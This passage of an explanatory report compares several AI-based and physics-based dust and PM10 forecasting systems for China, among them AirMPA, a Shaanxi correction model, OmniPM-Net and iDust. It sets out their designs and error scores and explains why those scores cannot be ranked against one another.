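Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AirMPA*, apply the same division of labour to global pollution. For each 12-hour step, their network receives:

- the two most recent maps of pollution
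- the weather at the start and end of the step, which in live use comes from FuXi-2.0, a Chinese AI weather model
- estimates of emissions at both times

AirMPA forecasts 13 pollutants for five days on a grid of about 40 kilometres. It was more accurate than the Copernicus forecast in about 90% of comparisons, and in all comparisons beyond 48 hours. It also consistently outperformed Aurora. Training took about 72 hours on one graphics processor.

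The emission estimates probably help more with cities than with deserts. A factory's emissions change fairly little from day to day, but a desert may emit no dust for a week and then an enormous amount in an afternoon. The 12-hour steps are also too long to show the hour when dust will arrive.

### The 5-kilometre system in Shaanxi

Sha and colleagues kept a full physics-based model and used machine learning only to correct its results. Their system covers Shaanxi, the province east of Gansu, in 5-kilometre cells. It is a useful comparison for the Lanzhou maps because Sha and colleagues describe how they produced the fine detail and how large the errors are.

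They began with the ground. Many dust models use a fixed map of erodibility, which expresses how easily each patch of soil gives off dust. The Shaanxi team made a new one for each month from satellite and soil data:

erodibility = L × (1 − G) × S × e^(−m)

L is 1 for desert, dry land and grassland, and 0 elsewhere. G is the share of the ground covered by green plants, S is the share of sand in the soil, and m is the soil's moisture, capped at 0.1. Moisture can therefore lower the result by only about 10%, so plants and sand influence the map much more.

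The new map added source areas in southern Mongolia, Qinghai and Gansu that the old one had missed. The team tested it on two severe storms in March 2021. With the better soil data, the model's underestimate of PM10 in Beijing shrank from 82% to 13% for the second storm, but only from 97% to 91% for the first.

To separate dust from the rest of the measured PM10, the team then trained a program on dust-free hours to estimate ordinary pollution, using the weather and levels of other pollutants. They subtracted that estimate from the measured PM10 to get the amount of dust. At the peak of the first storm in Yulin, in northern Shaanxi, the monitors measured 4,613 micrograms of PM10 per cubic metre, of which an estimated 4,467 were dust.

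The team trained three more programs on data from the springs of 2018 to 2022 to estimate how the physics-based model's dust differed from these values. A fourth program combined their results. The team then applied the correction to spring 2023, which had seven dust events, and compared total PM10 with measurements at 51 stations.

| During the dust events of spring 2023 | Physics-based model | After correction |
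|---|---|---|
| Average error, in micrograms | 203 too high | 124 too low |
| RMSE | 410 | 173 |

The correction cut the RMSE by more than half but replaced an overestimate with an underestimate, which can matter a great deal in a severe storm. In the team's comparison for 9 to 12 April 2023, PM10 peaked at 754 micrograms per cubic metre in the observations, 2,062 in the physics-based model and 361 after correction. The paper also mentions hourly readings of 1,000 to 1,200 in Yulin, so the corrected peak may have been even further below the highest concentrations. With a warning threshold of 500, a forecaster would have correctly issued a warning based on the raw model but not on the corrected forecast.

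Sha and colleagues attribute the missed peaks partly to a shortage of extreme storms in the training data. AI-GAMFS was trained on data from a much longer period, but it has the same problem.

The Shaanxi results are also not forecasts, because the physics-based model ran for a month at a time with MERRA-2 supplying the weather at the edges of its area throughout. A real forecast would have to use predicted weather, which adds errors that this test left out. The results show what correction can do when the large-scale weather is nearly right, and they are probably better than the same system would achieve three days ahead.

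### Combining station and map forecasts in OmniPM-Net

*OmniPM-Net* (He and Wang, 2026) combines two forecasts. The first comes from a neural network that links China's air-quality stations. It uses the past 72 hours of measurements and an American weather forecast, which makes it accurate at short range, but it gives values only at the stations. The second is the Copernicus forecast, which covers the whole country but often gets the amount of PM10 at a particular place wrong.

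OmniPM-Net spreads the station forecasts over a map with cells about 25 kilometres wide and blends them with the Copernicus map. The weight given to each forecast varies with place and lead time. One hour ahead, the station forecast gets about 75% of the weight. The weights are equal at around 24 hours, and after that the Copernicus forecast gets slightly more.

He and Wang trained the system on data from 2022 and 2023 and tested it at 1,618 urban stations throughout 2024. The figures below cover all lead times up to 108 hours.

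| Forecast | Mean absolute error, in micrograms | Same, for the highest tenth of readings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copernicus | 30.0 | 97.5 | 0.33 |
| Station network | 22.0 | 80.1 | 0.48 |
| OmniPM-Net | 21.1 | 72.8 | 0.55 |

Combining the forecasts lowered the station network's error by only 4% overall, but by 9% for the highest readings, which matter most for dust.

In He and Wang's test of severe episodes, with PM10 above 250 micrograms, more than 80% of the Copernicus forecast's alarms were false. OmniPM-Net avoided many of those false alarms and maintained its detection rate at longer lead times, where the station network missed far more episodes. OmniPM-Net had the best threat score at every lead time, and its advantage was clearest beyond 24 hours. He and Wang plot its detection and false-alarm rates but don't state the numbers.

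Fewer than one in five of the Copernicus forecast's alarms were correct, so its threat score must have been below 0.20. Beating that score does not by itself make OmniPM-Net a reliable warning system.

The test is strict because He and Wang scored every station and hour separately. A storm that arrives two hours later than forecast therefore adds both false alarms and misses.

The system is weakest in parts of the arid northwest and along the northern border, where dust matters most. It was less accurate there than the station network alone. Stations are sparse in these areas, and errors in the Copernicus forecast near the deserts can make the blend worse. Away from the stations, the map largely follows the Copernicus pattern, and nobody has checked it against measurements.

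The Copernicus forecast correctly predicted, about 60 hours ahead, when the dust storm of late March 2024 would peak in Lanzhou, but it predicted far too little dust. OmniPM-Net came closer to the measured peak. Its developers think the maps could be used for health advice in places without a monitor.

### iDust, a physics-based alternative

Physics-based models have also become faster and more detailed. *iDust* (Chen, Chong and colleagues, 2025) describes a global model with 12-kilometre cells that produces hourly dust forecasts for ten days. About 22 of its cells would fit into one AI-GAMFS cell near Lanzhou. PreventionWeb's *New dust forecast system "iDust" helps renewable energy industry manage solar losses* gives the cell size as 10 kilometres.

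Many dust services run a separate dust model after a weather model has finished. iDust calculates dust inside the part of the weather model that moves the air, which adds only about one-eighth to the computing the weather forecast needs. A run that starts from midnight Greenwich time is ready by six in the morning. The delay for the Copernicus forecast is about 12 hours, according to He and Wang.

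The developers designed iDust for solar and wind power companies, which have to tell grid operators in advance how much electricity they will supply. According to PreventionWeb, ignoring dust can lead to overestimating available solar energy by up to 25%.

Chen and colleagues compared iDust with the Copernicus forecast and with MERRA-2 over China from March to May 2023, and in three extreme dust events. They report that iDust captured the strength and timing of dust better than either, but their summary contains no scores. If iDust does represent storms better than MERRA-2, that is a further sign of errors in MERRA-2, the data that AI-GAMFS learned from.

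iDust still needs far more computing than an AI model. But for a user who wants to know the hour when dust will reach a particular solar farm, hourly values in 12-kilometre cells may be worth more than a forecast that takes 36 seconds.

### Why the scores do not give a ranking

The systems differ in almost everything that affects a score:

| System | Grid | Lead time | Starting data | Dust emission | Verification |
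|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-GAMFS | About 50 km, world | 5 days, every 3 hours | NASA's GEOS-FP analysis | Learned from MERRA-2 | MERRA-2; ground-based observations |
| AIFS-COMPO | About 80 km, world | 5 days, every 3 hours; 10 days in one test | Two Copernicus snapshots | Learned from Copernicus data | Stations and Copernicus analysis, 2024 |
| Aurora | About 40 km, world | 5 days | Copernicus analysis | Learned from Copernicus data; PM10 only | Copernicus analysis, May–November 2022 |
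| AI-DUST | – | – | AI weather forecast | Physics-based scheme | 14 strong events, spring 2025 |
| AirMPA | About 40 km, world | 5 days, every 12 hours | Two Copernicus pollution maps; AI weather forecast | Emission estimates as an input | Comparison with Copernicus and Aurora; stations |
| Shaanxi system | 5 km, one province | None; simulates past weather | MERRA-2 | Physics-based formula with monthly soil maps | 51 stations, spring 2023 |
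| OmniPM-Net | About 25 km, China | 4.5 days | Station forecast and Copernicus forecast | None of its own | 1,618 stations, 2024 |
| iDust | 12 km, world | 10 days, every hour | – | Dust module inside the weather model | China, spring 2023; three extreme events |

The RMSEs of these three systems don't show which one forecasts dust best, because each was calculated on different data. OmniPM-Net's RMSE of 58 micrograms is for PM10 at city stations in all seasons. AI-GAMFS's RMSE of 63 micrograms at 72 hours is for dust across East Asia, measured against a reanalysis. The corrected Shaanxi system's RMSE is 173 micrograms, but it covers only dust events, when concentrations and errors are much higher.

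Threat scores are also hard to compare. CUACE/Dust averaged 0.31 a day ahead in 2006, while the Copernicus forecast must have scored below 0.20 in 2024. The lower score does not mean that forecasts got worse, because the two were tested differently. Zhou and colleagues scored CUACE/Dust on map squares about 100 kilometres across during known dust events, while He and Wang scored the Copernicus forecast at single stations, hour by hour, for a whole year.

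Many of the developers compare their systems with the Copernicus forecast, but this doesn't make their results comparable with each other. ECMWF updates that forecast frequently, so the version used to test Aurora in 2022 differed from the one used to test AIFS-COMPO in 2024. The developers also chose different quantities, places and seasons, all of which affect the size of a system's lead over Copernicus.

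Wang and colleagues ran the closest thing to a common test. They started AirMPA, Aurora and the Copernicus model from the same pollution maps, so none had the advantage of better starting data. The three still used different weather data after that, and the result covers pollution in general, not dust specifically.

A common test for dust would have to settle several details that the separate studies leave open:

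- **The reference.** PM10 monitors are independent of both NASA's and ECMWF's models. The Shaanxi team's method of subtracting ordinary pollution would make them a fairer check on forecasts of dust alone.
- **The clock.** Lead time should run from the moment a forecast reaches users. A Copernicus forecast for 24 hours after its starting state gives only about 12 hours' notice.
- **The grid.** Because blurred forecasts can outscore sharp ones, researchers should average all forecasts to the coarsest grid, score them, and then score the originals again at the stations.

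An called in May 2026 for shared sets of observations and for coordination between physics-based and AI forecasts, which would make such a test easier to organise. The test might not show that one system is best overall. According to WMO, some AI systems are better suited to short local storms and others to large events that travel for several days, so researchers should score the two kinds separately.

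AI-GAMFS and Aurora could be tested first because the trained networks of both are public. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (2026) confirms that Aurora's pollution version is on Hugging Face. An outside group could run both models for every day of one spring and compare AI-GAMFS's surface dust and Aurora's PM10 with measurements from the same Chinese monitors.
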